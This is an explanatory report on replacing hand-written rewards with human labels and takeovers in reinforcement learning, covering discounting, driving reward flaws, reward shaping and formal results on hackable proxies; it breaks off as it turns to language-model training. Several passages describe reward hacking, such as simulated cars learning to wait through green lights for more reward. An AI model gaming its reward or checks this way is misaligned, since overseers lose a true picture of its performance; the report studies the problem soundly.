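# Reward-free human-in-the-loop reinforcement learning: learning from human labels and actions instead of hand-designed rewards

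## Reward functions, policies and human input

Reinforcement learning (RL) is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns a task by acting and receiving a numerical reward for each step. An engineer usually writes the rule that computes this reward by hand. Reward-free human-in-the-loop RL replaces the handwritten rule with human guidance: people approve or reject what the agent did, choose between two recordings of it, demonstrate the task, or take over the controls when the agent goes wrong. Robotics and driving researchers train agents this way, as do companies that build chatbots.

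*Agent-Agnostic Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) describes the usual approach, in which an engineer designs the reward function and the learning algorithm and then intervenes only to debug. The paper adds that this is often infeasible, partly because reward functions are hard to specify. Many RL researchers don't face this difficulty because they work on benchmarks that already include a reward function. In *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Roy (2024) points out that anyone who builds a real application has to supply one, and that the choice can decide whether the project works.

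### A car that learns to drive 40 km

Suppose a car has to learn to reach a destination 40 km away. Ten times a second, it registers its state, which includes its position, its speed, the road ahead and the traffic around it, and picks an action, which is a setting of steering, throttle and brake. The policy is the rule for picking an action in each state, and training changes this rule. At a steady 60 km/h the trip takes 40 minutes, so the car picks 24,000 actions.

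Each choice earns a reward r. The return adds the rewards up over the run, usually with later ones shrunk by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

*Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) gives an example with a discount factor of γ = 0.99. A reward of 1 counts as 0.86 after 15 steps and 0.84 after 17, so discounting favours the quicker route. As a rule of thumb, γ = 1 − 1/T makes the agent look about T steps ahead. At ten steps a second, an agent with γ = 0.95 looks about two seconds ahead.

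Over a 40-minute drive, a discount factor of γ = 0.99 reduces a reward of 1 at the destination to roughly 10⁻¹⁰⁵ at the start, which is effectively zero. For the reward to still matter at the start, γ would have to be about 0.99996.

To choose well now, the car needs an estimate of what follows from each action. This is the Q value: Q(s, a) is the return to expect from taking action a in state s and following the policy from there. Given accurate Q values for the best policy, driving is simple, because the car just takes the action with the highest one. Temporal-difference (TD) learning is a way of getting them without waiting for the end of each trip. After every step it moves the old estimate towards a slightly better informed one:

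Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here s′ is the next state, the maximum runs over the actions a′ available there, and η sets the size of each correction. This version is called Q-learning.

A coarse version of the trip shows how the formula spreads the effect of arriving backwards, one leg per completed trip. The 40 km trip has four legs of 10 km, and the agent chooses to drive or wait at the start of each. Arriving earns 1 and everything else earns 0. With γ = 0.9, η = 1 and every Q value starting at 0, the first trip changes only the value of driving on the fourth leg, which becomes 1. The second trip raises the value for the third leg to 0.9, and the third trip raises the value for the second leg to 0.81. The value of driving at kilometre 0 stays at 0 until the fourth trip, when it rises to 0.729.

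Once the car has tried waiting at the start, its estimated value for that action is 0.9 × 0.729, or about 0.66, so it leaves immediately. With γ = 1, both actions would be worth 1 and the car would have no reason to leave immediately. Murphy makes this point with a similar toy grid.

### What the person wants, what the test measures, what the agent receives

This arithmetic is the same wherever the rewards come from, and whether or not they reflect what anyone wants.

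Intent is what the person wants, treated here as a ranking of possible car trips, and it is rarely simple. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) lists progress, time, collisions, obedience to the law, fuel, wear, the passenger's experience and effects on people outside the car, and notes that passengers, regulators and pedestrians will weigh these differently. People judge the finished agent by the task metric, such as the share of trips completed. The reward is the number the agent receives during training.

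Knox and colleagues illustrate the difference with two drives. In one, the car drives well until it crashes halfway; in the other, it never leaves its parking space. They presume that anyone with a legitimate stake prefers the parked car. The table adds a third drive, in which the car arrives safely. Its last column scores all three drives with a reward that Peng, Mo and colleagues give for the driving simulator MetaDrive in *Learning from Active Human Involvement through Proxy Value Propagation* (2025): 1 point per metre of progress, up to 0.1 per step for speed, −5 for a collision and 10 for reaching the destination. The totals are undiscounted.

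| Drive | Rank by intent | Success | Route completed | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrives safely | 1 | 1 | 100% | about 42,400 |
| Stays parked | 2 | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| Crashes at 20 km | 3 | 0 | 50% | about 21,200 |

The same drive ranks best in every column. A parked car and a wrecked one get the same success score, but the wrecked car scores higher on both route completion and return. The simulator's own routes are far shorter than 40 km, so the size of these totals isn't a fair criticism of its design, but the ranking is, because it holds for any crash more than about five metres into the trip. The metric's failure is less serious in practice because people who run benchmarks usually report several measures, and Peng and colleagues count crashes separately.

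The people who trained the cars in these experiments knew how the simulator computes success and route completion, but the agent saw neither metric. The metrics served only to grade the agent afterwards, as a stand-in for human preferences. A high success rate is therefore direct evidence of how well the agent scores on the metric, and shows that it does what people intended only as far as the metric tracks that intent.

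### Sparse and dense rewards

A success reward is 1 on arrival and 0 otherwise. It is sparse because almost every step gets 0, whereas the per-metre term in the MetaDrive reward is dense because every step gets a nonzero reward.

The sparse reward is easier to specify correctly but harder to learn from. After 40 minutes, the car receives one number for 24,000 choices, and the learning algorithm has to determine which of them mattered. RL researchers call this problem credit assignment. Learning is even harder at first, because an untrained car will not cover 40 km by accident, so its reward is 0 whatever it does.

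How much a sparse reward hurts learning depends on how often the agent already succeeds. *Video Models Can Reason with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports training a model on puzzles with a reward only for complete success. On mazes, its score rose from 66.1 to 72.9 over 1,000 training steps. On a harder puzzle called FlowFree, it went from 2.4 to 2.5. When success is within reach, a sparse reward may only slow learning. In *Autonomous Diffractometry Enabled by Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an agent that had to bring a crystal to a target orientation learned more slowly from a sparse reward than from a dense one, but eventually performed just as well.

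*Spatial But Not Temporal Reward Sparsity Drives Slow Policy Learning* (2026) distinguishes between having few good actions and receiving the reward only at the end, both of which are usually called sparse reward. When both are present, the scarcity of good actions is the main reason learning is slow. If this also holds for driving, a bend that allows only a narrow range of steering angles slows the car's learning more than the 40-minute wait for the reward does.

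Most driving researchers have used dense rewards. Early work rewarded forward speed and ended the run on an infraction, but Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025) report in *CaRL* that this succeeded only on roads with no other traffic. Later designs added up separate rewards for speed, position, orientation and comfort. Of the 19 papers on RL for driving that Knox and colleagues reviewed, 13 clearly used reward shaping, meaning that they rewarded the car for behaviour that usually goes with good driving, such as keeping to the middle of the lane, as well as for good outcomes.

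Shaping can lead to reward hacking, a known danger in which the agent scores well through behaviour the designer did not want. Jaeger and colleagues trained cars in a simulator with a popular dense reward for holding the right speed, which is zero at a red light. Because the simulator's lights stay red for long stretches, some cars learned to sit through the green and earn more reward at the next red.

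A designer can shape rewards safely by giving each state a score Φ, such as minus the number of kilometres left, and adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward at each step. Murphy explains that an extra reward of this form changes the return only by a constant, so the best policy stays the same. With γ = 1, the car gains a point for each kilometre forward and loses it if it turns back, so driving in circles adds no net reward. Knox and colleagues examined eight of the papers that shaped their rewards, and none discussed such a guarantee.

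Jaeger and colleagues compared the popular dense reward, which includes hints about how to drive, with a simpler one based on the share of the route covered. The simpler reward is also given at every step, so it is not sparse in time, but it contains no such hints. With 256 samples per update, the usual setting, the dense reward produced a driving score of 34, against 21 for the simpler one. With 1,024 samples, the dense reward's score fell to 2 and the simpler one's rose to 38. The engineers' preference for hints was reasonable under the training settings they had, but it may not hold when those settings change.

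### Labels and actions

Human input consists of labels and actions. A label is a judgement of behaviour that the agent has already shown, such as a thumbs up, a mark against one bad action, or a choice between two clips. People provide actions by doing the task themselves, either in recorded demonstrations or in interventions, where they take control from the agent during training.

The practical difference between labelling and intervening is timing. If a car drifts towards a parked van, a person giving labels marks this as bad afterwards, perhaps a second later or the next day, when the car has already hit or missed the van. A safety driver grabs the wheel before the car reaches the van. Peng and colleagues call labelling passive involvement and intervention active involvement, and argue that passive involvement leaves the risk in driving unbounded.

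The takeover also gives the learner more information than a label would, because it shows how to correct the drift as well as that the drift was bad. However, people can label behavior without being able to do the task themselves. For example, anyone can watch two clips of a six-legged robot and pick the one in which it walks better, even though nobody can steer the robot by setting the torque at every joint.

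Some schemes fall between the two. Abel and colleagues let an overseer block the agent's move into a lava pit and penalize the agent heavily for it. The overseer intervenes before the agent falls in, as a safety driver would, but doesn't show it where to go instead.

### Three meanings of "reward-free"

The phrase "reward-free" has at least three uses in current research, and a method can qualify under one and fail under another.

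In this report, "reward-free" means that the learner receives no hand-designed reward. Peng and colleagues use the term this way for a method that removes r from the TD update and uses human takeovers to set some of the Q values directly. Plain imitation of demonstrations also qualifies, as does the basic form of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method behind chatbots such as GPT-4 and Claude 3. Basic RLHF does use rewards, but they come from a model learned from people's choices between answers.

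Researchers who train language models usually use "reward-free" to mean that no separate reward model is trained. *An Overview of Large Language Models for Statisticians* (2025) classifies RLHF as "reward-based" and gives direct preference optimization (DPO), which adjusts the policy directly from pairs of preferred and rejected answers, as its main reward-free example. The usage has spread to image and video generation, where *Reinforcement Learning-driven Diffusion Models* (2026) has a section headed "Reward-free DPO". DPO is therefore reward-free under both definitions, while RLHF is reward-free only under this report's definition.

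Theorists also use "reward-free" to describe exploration that takes place before anyone has specified a reward. In the set-up of *On Reward-Free Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2020), the agent first explores its environment for a number of episodes and records states and actions, but no reward values. It then receives a reward function and must compute a good policy from the records alone. The advantage, according to *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (2020), is that the same records can be used with any number of reward functions, which suits engineers who keep revising theirs. The process doesn't require human input, and the reward function may well be handwritten. Neither RLHF nor DPO is reward-free in this sense.

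A method can have a human in the loop and still use a hand-designed reward. *Res-HIL* (2026) trains robot hands with human takeovers, but it keeps a sparse task reward and subtracts a penalty from the reward for the steps just before each takeover, with the largest penalty on the last step. RLIF is a borderline case. As *UniIntervene++* (2026) describes it, RLIF gives a negative reward at the start of each takeover. A person decides when that penalty applies, but an engineer wrote the rule that takeovers are penalized.

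Peng and colleagues argue that a reward "is not a necessity", because the aim is behaviour that people prefer, and people's own behaviour is the best evidence of what they prefer. Their method assumes a person who demonstrates well and stays attentive throughout training. Does replacing the written reward with human input bring behaviour closer to intent, and with what drawbacks?

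## What it means for a reward to match intent

Whether human input brings behaviour closer to intent depends on how closeness is measured, and the simplest measure compares rankings. A reward matches a person's intent if, for any two courses of behaviour A and B,

G(A) > G(B) exactly when the person prefers A to B,

where G is the return. Only the order counts, so doubling every reward changes nothing. The test suits people because, as Knox and colleagues point out, they find it hard to score drives consistently but often easy to say which of two is better. One pair in the wrong order is enough to prove a flaw, though it doesn't show how serious the flaw is.

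### A crash halfway

Suppose the reward for the 40 km trip is 1 point per kilometre, minus C points for a crash. Arriving scores 40, staying parked scores 0, and crashing at the halfway point scores 20 − C. If a person ranks arriving first, staying parked second and crashing last, the reward matches that ranking only when C is above 20. With C = 5, the crash scores 15, so a car that could only crash or stay parked would earn more by crashing.

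Ranking also allows for partial agreement. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues, 2025) proposes a score that takes the number of pairs on which the reward and the person agree, subtracts the number on which they disagree, and divides by the total, with an adjustment for ties. It runs from −1 to 1. In the paper's driving example, arriving returns 10, parking 0 and crashing −50. A fourth option, a policy that arrives nine times in ten and crashes otherwise, returns 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4 on average. The reward therefore ranks it above parking, but most people would presumably rather stay parked than accept a one-in-ten chance of a crash. The reward and the person agree on five of the six pairs, so the score is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67.

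The score seems to help engineers choose between rewards. Muslimani and colleagues asked 11 RL practitioners to pick the better of two reward functions for a small grid game. The practitioners picked the one that trained better agents 65% of the time when they saw only the functions, and 93% of the time when they also saw the scores. But the "expert" ranking behind the scores came from the game's task metric, so the study doesn't show how well the method works when a real person, who may be inconsistent, does the ranking.

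### The same test with gambles

The flaw shows up only when the fourth option is compared with the three certain outcomes. A stricter test therefore also ranks gambles, and requires that an agent maximizing the reward accept the same risks as the person.

In the 40 km example, let p be the chance of arriving and 1 − p the chance of crashing halfway. The reward is indifferent between driving and parking when the average return from driving is 0:

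40p + (1 − p)(20 − C) = 0, which gives p / (1 − p) = (C − 20) / 40

The ratio on the left is the number of successful trips per crash. Each successful trip covers 40 km and the crashed one covers 20, so the distance driven per crash is 40 × (C − 20)/40 + 20 = C. For any C above 20, a parked car and a car that crashes once per C kilometres therefore earn the same reward. The result doesn't depend on the crash happening halfway through the trip, because a car that drives C kilometres earns C points and loses them all in one crash.

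A reward can pass the ranking test and still permit very reckless driving. With C = 30, the three drives are in the right order, but the break-even policy crashes on four trips out of five.

Human drivers' crash rates give a sense of what C ought to be. AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Rates of Motor Vehicle Crashes, Injuries, and Deaths* (2017) lists American crash rates by age, based on police reports. Drivers aged 16 and 17 had 1,432 crashes per 100 million miles, or about one per 112,000 km, while drivers aged 50 to 59 had about one per 511,000 km. Knox and colleagues estimate the rate for a drunk 16- or 17-year-old by multiplying the sober rate by 37, which gives roughly one crash per 3,000 km.

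| C | Return of the halfway crash | Break-even crash rate on 40 km trips | Comparable drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15 | even a certain crash beats parking | none |
| 30 | −10 | 4 trips in 5 | none |
| 3,000 | −2,980 | 1 trip in 76 | drunk, aged 16–17 (estimate) |
| 112,000 | −111,980 | 1 trip in 2,800 | aged 16–17 |
| 511,000 | −510,980 | 1 trip in 12,800 | aged 50–59 |

These are actual crash rates, which aren't the same as the rates people find acceptable. Knox and colleagues treat them as very rough bounds. American law forbids the drunk teenager to drive but permits the sober one, so the crash rate society accepts presumably lies between theirs.

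Raising C doesn't fix every mismatch between reward and intent. Knox and colleagues compare a car that always stops halfway with one that completes half its trips and never starts the others. At 1 point per kilometre, both average 20 points, and C has no effect because neither car crashes. Yet the researchers would much rather have a ride service that cancels half the time than one that always drops them halfway to work.

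### Nineteen papers on driving

Knox and colleagues applied both tests to published rewards. They collected 19 papers on RL for driving, including every one they found at leading robotics and machine-learning venues when they began and some from venues that specialise in driving. They arbitrarily chose 10 for close study and wrote to the researchers for missing details. A collision appeared to be impossible in one of the 10, which left nine to test.

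Seven of the nine rewards gave the halfway crash a higher return than staying parked. The formulas show why. A system called CIRL received points equal to its speed in km/h every tenth of a second and lost 100 points for hitting a vehicle or pedestrian. At 60 km/h, it earned those points back in two tenths of a second. In a reward published with the driving simulator CARLA, a metre of progress added 1 point, while a total wreck, on Knox and colleagues' reading, subtracted 0.00002.

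The other two rewards passed the ranking test but failed on gambles. The stricter one came from LeTS-Drive, a system for driving through crowds, and was used on routes of about 40 metres. A successful drive returned about −31, because every step carried a small penalty, and a car that stayed parked until the time limit returned −120. A crash returned about −2,340. (Knox and colleagues print −516, which leaves out the part of the penalty that depends on speed, but their final result uses the full amount.) Driving therefore breaks even with staying parked at a 96% chance of arriving, which on routes this short means one crash per kilometre. The other reward, for crossing intersections, broke even at one crash per 110 metres.

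None of the nine reward functions required safer driving than a drunk 16- or 17-year-old's. Knox and colleagues say that even the strictest would favor a car that crashes 2,000 times as often as that teenager. Their multiplier and the AAA Foundation's rates give a figure nearer 3,000, which hardly changes the conclusion.

These results call for caution, partly because one of the seven failures was a racing video game, to which Knox and colleagues say real-world safety standards shouldn't apply. Without it, six of eight rewards rank the crash above parking. The returns are also estimates. Knox and colleagues assumed a route of 1 km where they didn't know the length, and flawless driving until the crash. The gaps between returns are mostly hundreds or thousands of points, so moderately different assumptions probably wouldn't change the order. Knox and colleagues also ignored discounting, although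 nearly all the papers used it in training. If anything, this makes the rewards look better, because discounting shrinks the penalty for a distant crash to almost nothing.

More importantly, the tests evaluate the rewards, not the cars trained on them. All seven failing rewards still gave arriving the highest return of the three, so a car that could reliably arrive would only lower its return by crashing. The flaw matters when arrival is uncertain, for example when the car must choose between waiting behind a lorry and overtaking it on a bend.

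An engineer could also defend a low crash penalty by arguing that it helps the agent learn. An untrained agent crashes constantly. If it loses 100,000 points per crash, its best option may be not to drive, and then it would never learn how. Knox and colleagues reply that the engineer can start with a policy that already drives tolerably, or start with a small penalty and raise it to its true value as the driving improves. Both suggestions are sensible, but the researchers leave it to future work to show that cars can learn this way.

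### Paying for means, and leaving out ends

Knox and colleagues found reward shaping in 13 of 19 papers, judged two more arguable, and found none in the remaining four. The 13 papers shaped their rewards with rules of thumb such as keeping to the middle of the lane, overtaking, steering straight, not changing lanes and keeping the turn signal off.

Rules of thumb have exceptions. For example, a penalty for changing lanes also discourages the car from moving away from a pedestrian behaving unpredictably. The cars in the racing game reportedly didn't take the best line through the track, partly because the reward kept them in the centre.

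A fuel penalty, like shaping, can discourage a car from accelerating out of danger, but Knox and colleagues distinguish the two because people care about fuel. If fuel is weighted correctly, trading a little of it against a little time can improve the whole trip. Nobody cares about lane position for its own sake, so a car that gains points for it by driving less safely has made the trip worse. Shaping can hide this harm because the agent learns faster even though the best behaviour it can reach gets worse.

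Potential-based shaping, which adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) at each step, avoids this. Over a run of T steps, each intermediate Φ appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and everything cancels except the two ends:

total shaping = γᵀΦ(last state) − Φ(first state)

In a run that never ends, with γ below 1 and bounded Φ, the first term shrinks to zero. The returns of all trajectories from the same starting state then change by the same amount. Muslimani and colleagues prove that this preserves the whole ranking of trajectories and of gambles over them, not just the best policy, as long as the options being compared have the same distribution of starting states.

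Shaping is easy to get wrong when trips end. Suppose Φ is the number of kilometres covered and γ = 1. The shaping then gives 1 point per kilometre, like the reward in the 40 km example, and a car that crashes halfway keeps its 20 points. To prevent this, the designer has to set Φ to 0 in every state where a run ends. Crashing halfway then subtracts the 20 points, arriving subtracts 40, and the parked car has earned none. The shaping adds up to 0 for all three drives, so their ranking depends only on the separate rewards the designer sets for arriving and crashing.

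A reward can also fail to match intent by leaving something out. If it has no term for passenger comfort, two drives that differ only in comfort get the same return, however violent one of them is. Whether the designer forgot comfort or thought it obvious, the effect is the same as if the passenger didn't care about it. Any gain in an included term, however small, also outweighs any loss of comfort. If braking late saves a tenth of a second and the reward penalizes time, the best policy under that reward always brakes late.

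Once added, the missing term needs a weight. Knox and colleagues suggest pricing everything in money, and were surprised at how many prices already exist. For example, the US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020. Knox and colleagues don't claim to have a complete reward for driving, and some items they list, such as obeying the law, have no obvious price.

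### What no reward can express

Some preferences cannot be expressed by any Markov reward, the standard kind, which depends only on the current step.

*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) identifies exactly which preferences over gambles a Markov reward can match. The paper gives five conditions. Four are the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms of rational choice: the person can compare any two gambles, has no circular preferences, keeps the same preference when both options are mixed with the same third one, and, for any option between a better and a worse one, finds some mix of those two equally good. The fifth requires that adding the same first step before two futures either shrinks the difference between them by a fixed factor or leaves it unchanged. A matching reward exists if and only if all five conditions hold, and its discount factor may vary from step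 to step.

A passenger who refuses any risk of a crash has no break-even point, so no finite C is large enough. Firm limits cause a similar problem. Suppose a regulator wants the fastest service that crashes on at most one trip in 10,000. A policy becomes unacceptable as soon as it exceeds that limit, but average returns change smoothly with the crash rate. Engineers can handle such limits by keeping them separate from the reward, as Roy does in a chapter on constrained RL. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) reaches the related conclusion that no redesign of the reward can reproduce an objective that isn't an expected utility, meaning an average of scores over the possible outcomes.

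In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) ask whether a Markov reward can express a task, without relying on preferences over gambles. They consider three ways to state a task: a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, and a ranking of runs. For each, they prove that no Markov reward fits some tasks in some environments. Their simplest example is a task that lets an agent on a grid move in any direction, as long as it always moves in the same one.

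Suppose a car passes two traffic islands, and the lanes rejoin after each. The passenger wants it to take the same side both times but doesn't mind which. Left-left must beat left-right, so going left at the second island must earn a higher reward than going right. But right-right must also beat right-left, which requires the opposite, so no reward values satisfy both. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards to Express Multi-Objective, Risk-Sensitive, and Modal Tasks* (2024) gives the general rule that a Markov reward determines which actions are best in each state separately, so any policy that picks from those actions is also optimal. No Markov reward can therefore make "play rock, paper and scissors with equal probability" the only optimal policy.

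To see how often no reward matches a set of acceptable policies, Abel and colleagues drew random sets in tiny environments, typically with four states and three actions, and checked whether a matching reward existed for each. In nearly every setting, some sets had none, and the share with a reward fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. Random sets of policies aren't much like the tasks people want done, so these results are weak evidence of how often a robotics engineer will run into the problem.

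The repair is often simple, too. If the state records which side the car took at the first island, an ordinary reward can penalise switching. Bowling and colleagues note that later work fixed one of the original counterexamples similarly, by adding to the state. They reject another counterexample, which concerns what the agent would do in a state it never reaches, because both policies lead to identical outcomes.

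Abel and colleagues also give an efficient method that finds a fitting reward or reports that none exists. It requires a complete model of a finite environment and an explicit statement of which policies are acceptable. Someone who had both for city traffic would already know most of what the system was supposed to learn. They also prove that a task can have a fitting reward in each of several environments but no single reward that fits them all, which is probably more troubling in practice. An engineer who tests a reward in one simulated town can't assume that it expresses the same task in another.

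This alone does not favour human input. A person can easily say that left-left is better than left-right, but if the engineer uses such answers to fit a reward model that scores one step at a time, the model has the same limitation as a handwritten reward.

### When a proxy can be hacked

If the written reward is only a stand-in for what people want, when is it safe to train on it? Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, turn this into a precise condition. Let J₁ be the average return of a policy under the true reward and J₂ its average return under the stand-in, or proxy. The pair is hackable if there are two policies π and π′ with

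J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

Moving from π′ to π improves the proxy score but makes the actual result worse. The ranking test with ties allowed rules this out, since the proxy may score two policies equally but may never reverse their true order.

Skalse and colleagues illustrate the difference between hackable and unhackable proxies with a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to the owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic and bedroom is unhackable because, although it omits the kitchen, it never ranks a worse result above a better one. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable because cleaning the attic scores 1 and cleaning both other rooms scores 0, though the owner values the two rooms more. Ignoring differences in value can also make a proxy hackable. A proxy that gives 1 point for every room is unhackable when the true values of the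 attic, bedroom and kitchen are 1, 1.5 and 2. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead, the proxy ranks cleaning the attic and bedroom, truly worth 2.5, above cleaning the kitchen alone.

These examples allow the robot only eight fixed choices. For any finite set of policies that differ in what they do, Skalse and colleagues prove that every true reward has an unhackable proxy that is not constant and ranks the policies differently from the true reward. Once the set includes all policies that choose their actions at random, with any probabilities, an unhackable proxy must rank every policy exactly as the true reward does, unless one of the two rewards treats all policies alike. The same holds when the set is limited to those that come close to the best possible score.

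The crash penalty shows why. Suppose the true C is 100,000 and the proxy's C is 30. Both rewards rank the three certain drives in the same order, so the pair is unhackable over those drives. Now add a policy that arrives nine times in ten and otherwise crashes halfway. It scores 35 under the proxy and −9,962 under the true reward, while parking scores 0 under both, so the two rewards rank this policy and parking in opposite orders. The theorem in effect applies the gamble test to all policies at once. These include random policies, which can mix many outcomes in any proportion, and two rewards that weigh the outcomes differently will rank some of those mixtures differently.

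Nearly every reward anyone has written fails this definition, which is a reason not to apply it too strictly. Skalse and colleagues call it "arguably too strict" and write that "hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking". A single reversed pair of policies makes a reward hackable, even if the difference is trivial or no learning algorithm would ever find the policies. The definition also counts harmless reversals. For example, a dishwashing robot that solved climate change would score badly on dishes and very well on human welfare, but training would not realistically produce one. The proofs cover only finite environments and Markov rewards.

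Skalse and colleagues cite experiments by Pan and colleagues, who deliberately built flawed proxy rewards for several environments and found reward hacking in five of nine settings. They also describe cases in which the true reward rises with the proxy for a while, then suddenly collapses as training continues, so an engineer who stops checking while both are rising would miss the collapse.

The theorem does show that a designer can't write a narrow reward for one task, leave everything else out, and be sure that no amount of optimisation will harm the things left out. To get that assurance, the designer has to limit which policies the agent can adopt, limit how hard it optimises, or test the finished policy before anyone relies on it. Skalse and colleagues also suggest methods that don't maximise a reward, such as imitation. They consider rewards learned from people "almost certainly hackable"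 too.

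## The argument against hand-designed rewards

Skalse and colleagues' theorem makes almost every written reward hackable in principle, but an engineer can live with a flaw that never affects what the agent does. The case for giving up written rewards therefore needs evidence about real designers and real training. It has four premises:

1. Designers write rewards by trial and error.
2. Rewards written this way fail to express what their designers want.
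3. The harder an agent optimises such a reward, the wider the gap between its behaviour and what the designer wants.
4. Human input, such as labels and takeovers, misses by less.

### Designers write rewards by trial and error

In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) surveyed 24 RL practitioners and found that 92% had used trial and error to design their most recent reward function. They add that every paper in Knox and colleagues' driving review reported doing the same.

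In practice, an engineer writes a reward, trains an agent on it, watches what the agent does, changes some numbers in the reward and trains again. Programmers debug in much the same way, and trial and error isn't a flaw in itself, but each trial tests the reward together with a particular learning algorithm, discount factor and learning rate. When the agent does badly, the engineer can't easily tell which of these caused the problem, and may change a sound reward to make up for a poor setting.

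Booth and colleagues call the result overfitting, meaning that the reward works with the algorithm and settings the engineer tried, but another reward does better across a wider range of them. They measured it in a small game called Hungry Thirsty, in which an agent spends 200 steps on a grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent is hungry on every step unless it has just eaten, it can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty on each step. The task metric is the number of steps on which it isn't hungry. A reward in this game consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

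The researchers trained agents on 5,196 such rewards and ranked the rewards by the agents' scores on the task metric. Then they changed the discount factor (γ) or the learning rate and ranked them again. The rankings had almost nothing in common, with correlations between 0.04 and 0.12, where 1 means identical. One reward produced about 94,000 well-fed steps out of the 400,000 in training with γ = 0.8, but about 13,000 with γ = 0.99.

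Changing the learning algorithm had a similar effect. Booth and colleagues tested this with 107 human-written rewards that described the task correctly, at least on easy layouts. Across four algorithms, the correlations between reward rankings ranged from −0.08 to 0.25.

The 107 rewards came from a study in which 30 people with RL experience each had an hour to choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings. They tried about four rewards each. The researchers looked for overfitting among the 22 who had tried several rewards and whose final choice was correct on the easiest layouts. Fifteen of them (68%) had discarded a reward that clearly beat their final one under at least one of three standard algorithms. One participant dropped a reward that scored 138,092 with one of these algorithms and submitted another that scored 1,031.

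The 68% probably overstates the problem, because a discarded reward only had to lead by 20,000 well-fed steps over 5,000 episodes, an average of four steps per 200-step episode, under at least one algorithm. Overfitting makes training fragile, and it makes comparisons between algorithms unfair when the reward was tuned to one of them, but an overfitted reward can still accurately express what the designer wants.

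### Rewards written this way miss what their designers want

In the same study, 16 of the 30 participants (53%) submitted a reward that did not encode the task. Booth and colleagues computed the best policy for each reward, so slow or unlucky learning can't explain the failures. They required a reward to work wherever the food and water were. On the easiest layouts, 83% of the rewards passed, but with food and water as far apart as possible, only 47% did.

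Booth and colleagues trace most of these failures to a misunderstanding of what a reward is. They asked participants to think aloud, and 83% chose reward values by judging how good each situation was in itself. Only 30% mentioned that rewards add up over time.

One participant reasoned that being neither hungry nor thirsty is best (1), being both is worst (−1), and being only hungry (0.3) is better than being only thirsty (−0.35). Each number sounds sensible. If the food is nine steps from the water, then on a trip that goes well the agent earns 0.3 on each of nine steps to the food, 1 on each of about ten steps of eating, and −1 on each of nine steps back to the water, when it is both hungry and thirsty. That makes 3.7 points over 28 steps, or 0.13 per step. On about six trips in ten, the agent becomes thirsty before it reaches the food.

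If the agent stays at the water and keeps drinking, it earns 0.3 on most steps and −1 on the one step in ten when thirst returns, an average of about 0.17 per step. The best policy under this reward is to drink forever and never eat. The participant was grading situations, but the algorithm adds up the grades, so the agent does better by staying in a mediocre situation than by giving up reward to reach an excellent one.

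A correct reward was easy to write. It gives 1 for each step without hunger and 0 otherwise, which copies the task metric, and every algorithm available to participants could learn from it. Yet 97% of participants added shaping. This reflects poorly on designers' habits, but it also suggests that better teaching or tools could prevent many of the errors. Engineers who design rewards for driving have a harder job, because they have no complete metric to copy.

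The study was limited to one gridworld, and most participants were students. They counted as experts if they had passed a course that covered RL in depth. All participants had an hour, and the bonus went to those whose agents performed best, whether or not their rewards were correct. An engineer with a few weeks would presumably notice an agent that never left the water. But the driving rewards that ranked a crash above a parked car came from published research, where the designers had more time.

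Rani, Booth and Sreedharan (2025), in *Goals vs. Rewards*, give a more hopeful picture of people with no expertise. They recruited 15 people online and showed them videos of a robot moving a suitcase, a robot stacking blocks and a self-driving car collecting a passenger. Participants described each task in two ways. They stated a goal by picking the facts that should be true at the end, and a reward by filling in a table of points for taking certain actions while certain facts were true.

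The researchers count a specification as correct if the behaviour in the video is optimal under it. A correct specification is underspecified if some other behaviour is also optimal. It is overspecified if it singles out the behaviour in the video but a smaller specification, with fewer facts or fewer nonzero scores, would do the same. Correctness alone is a weak test because a reward of zero everywhere makes every behaviour optimal, so it is correct for any video but gives the agent no guidance.

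| | Goals | Rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Correct and minimal | 4% | 2% |
| Correct but overspecified | 13% | 36% |
| Correct but underspecified | none | 9% |
| Incorrect | 82% | 53% |

People did better with rewards than with goals, which surprised the researchers. The most common mistake with goals was including a fact that was true during the task but not at the end. A participant might list "the robot is holding the suitcase" although the robot finally puts it down, and then no plan can satisfy the whole list. When new videos marked the facts that stopped being true, five new participants got 73% of goals and 67% of rewards right. In another variant, with 15 people and points for facts alone, both figures were 67%.

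So non-experts specified rewards about as well as goals, but not very well in absolute terms. The tasks were also simple, with six or seven facts and four or five actions each, no randomness, and no loops in which the agent could get stuck. Hungry Thirsty has both randomness and loops, such as drinking forever. Rani and colleagues also asked only for a reward that reproduced one video, whereas Booth and colleagues asked for one that worked on every layout. Rani and colleagues' results undercut the idea that only experts can write rewards, but they don't show that people who write rewards usually get them right.

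### Stronger optimisation widens the gap

Pan and colleagues' experiments on flawed rewards date from 2022. Newer studies involve training language models. In much of this work, a program checks each answer and the result of that check is the reward, so whoever writes the program is designing a reward by hand.

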